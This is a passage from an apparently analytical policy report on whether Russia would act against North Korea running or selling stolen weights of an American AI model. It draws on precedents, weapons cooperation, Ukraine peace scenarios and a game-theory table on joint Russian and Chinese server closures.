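Russia would react most strongly if the weights reached people who might attack Russians. Islamic State gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024, and Ukrainian hackers regularly attack Russian companies. North Korea is very unlikely to sell anything to Ukraine while its soldiers are helping Russia, but a criminal buyer could resell the weights to anyone.

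The practical danger would be limited, as in China's case, and Ukraine can get American models directly from their developers. Even so, Russian officials would lose little by arresting middlemen in Russia, and they could easily raise the matter with Kim under the treaty's promise to cooperate against terrorism.

### Weapons work

Russia already helps North Korea make weapons, so it would have little reason to object if North Korea used a stolen model for the same purpose. The model would also do little to reduce Kim's dependence on Moscow for equipment and parts.

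Moscow has been more careful with some technologies than others. Doo Jin-ho, a South Korean defence analyst, expected it to be "very, very cautious" about helping with a nuclear-powered submarine, which needs a small reactor and could bring nuclear missiles closer to the American mainland (Choe and Nechepurenko, 2025, *North Korea gets a weapons bonanza from Russia*). Air defences may be another example. A Ukrainian intelligence official says North Korea asked for the long-range S-400 system and has received the shorter-range Pantsir, according to 황.

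The evidence for this caution is fairly weak. Doo was making a prediction, and Russia may be keeping its S-400s because it needs them against Ukraine. In September 2025 South Korean media reported unconfirmed intelligence that Russia had supplied parts of a submarine reactor after all.

Even if Moscow is as cautious as Doo thought, it would not necessarily stop North Korea from running the model outside Russia. Russia can delay supplying a reactor for years without admitting that it has refused, but shutting down a North Korean server would be an open act against an ally. Russia also guards its reactors partly to protect its own secrets, whereas the stolen weights would belong to an American company. Its caution does suggest that it might refuse to host the model itself if Washington was likely to find out.

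### Would Russia ever act?

Russia's past actions are a better reason to think it might intervene. In December 2017 it voted for a UN resolution that required countries to send North Korean workers home, and it reported cutting their number from about 30,000 to about 11,500 during 2018. In January 2022 its security service arrested members of the ransomware group REvil and said it was acting at Washington's request. Russia has acted against both North Korean income and hackers on its own territory when it saw an advantage.

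Both cases came before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Since then, Russia has mostly done the opposite. In 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that tracked North Korea's sanctions evasion. The claim that Russia would never intervene is thus too strong, but Russia probably would not intervene during the war unless Russians were among the victims.

### Display and publication

If Kim presented the model as a North Korean invention, Moscow could praise it as a success for the partnership. If he admitted the theft, Moscow, like Beijing, would have little reason to punish him. Russian officials would object mainly if journalists traced the model to a Russian data centre while Putin was seeking concessions from Trump.

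Publishing the weights would help Russia more than China, because Russian developers are further behind. They would get for free what they might otherwise have paid for, and would have fewer legal worries than Chinese companies. But if North Korea had already secretly sold Russia a copy, publication would end Russia's advantage over everyone without one, giving Russia a new reason to prevent it.

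### If the war in Ukraine ended

A peace agreement would change Russia's calculation more than any particular use of the model. Suppose Washington and Seoul offered Russia benefits worth 5 units for closing a server. If Kim's retaliation would deprive Russia of shells and troops worth 12 units, Russia would leave the server running. If peace reduced their value to 3 units, closing the server would make sense.

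Seoul would probably have something to offer Russia. Russian deputy foreign minister Andrey Rudenko said that South Korea has signalled that it wants normal relations after the war and is discussing direct flights, AsiaOne reports. South Korea would also have good reason to ask Russia for help against North Korean hackers. ISW notes that they stole about $37 million in 2025 from Upbit, South Korea's largest cryptocurrency exchange.

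North Korea would still matter to Russia after the war in Ukraine ended. Russia would need years to refill its ammunition stores, might still want North Korean workers, and could expect another confrontation with the West. It would also be slow to give up an ally that had sent soldiers.

North Korea could also become more dependent on hacking. ISW warns that Russian investment tied to the war could make its economy depend on continued conflict. If income from the war fell, Kim would have more reason to use a stolen model for theft just as Moscow had less reason to protect him.

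### Would China and Russia wait for each other?

China could probably persuade Russia to close a server if it cared enough. Russia's economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, and *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s Summit* (Cole, 2026) quotes an analyst who thought the November summit showed that both Putin and Trump needed Xi's favour. Beijing would most likely use this influence if the model threatened Chinese people, and would be less likely to use it to protect American exchanges.

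The three leaders could raise the subject in the dialogue on preventing nuclear proliferation that they promised at their Shenzhen summit. They gave no timetable for it, but China's foreign minister said officials would stay in touch. Trump said they also discussed "confronting dangers" on the Korean Peninsula but did not explain what he meant, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says 'confronting dangers on Korean Peninsula' discussed at 3-way summit* (2026). As far as public accounts show, only Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails.

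Kim seems to watch such meetings closely. Ha (2026) judges in *Korean Peninsula Update, November 18, 2026* that North Korea probably restated its position on nuclear weapons to both countries before the summit. Kim would probably hear of any joint plan against his model, and his team could move the weights before the police arrived.

Whether each power waited for the other would depend on what was needed to stop the harm. If a private demand from either would be enough, each would prefer the other to make it and take the blame in Pyongyang. Closing servers would be much less effective if only one power did it, because a team expelled from one country could set up in the other. In the example below, closing the servers in both countries is worth 5 units to each power, closing them in only one is worth 1 unit to each, and each power that acts loses 3 units because it angers Kim.

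| | China closes its servers | China waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Russia closes its servers** | Russia +2, China +2 | Russia −2, China +1 |
| **Russia waits** | Russia +1, China −2 | Both 0 |

Both do best if they act together, but neither wants to act alone, so each would need to be fairly sure that the other would act too. Acting together might also hurt them less than the table suggests, since Kim could not punish one by moving closer to the other.

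The chance to copy the weights could ruin this cooperation. If China closed its servers first, the North Korean team might bring the model to Russia, where the security services could take a copy. If that copy were worth more than 1 unit to Moscow, Russia would gain more by waiting, even if it knew China would act. Chinese officials could expect this, and they would be tempted to do the same if Russia went first. An agreement would be easier once the model was several months old and neither country wanted it much, but by then less harm would be left to prevent.
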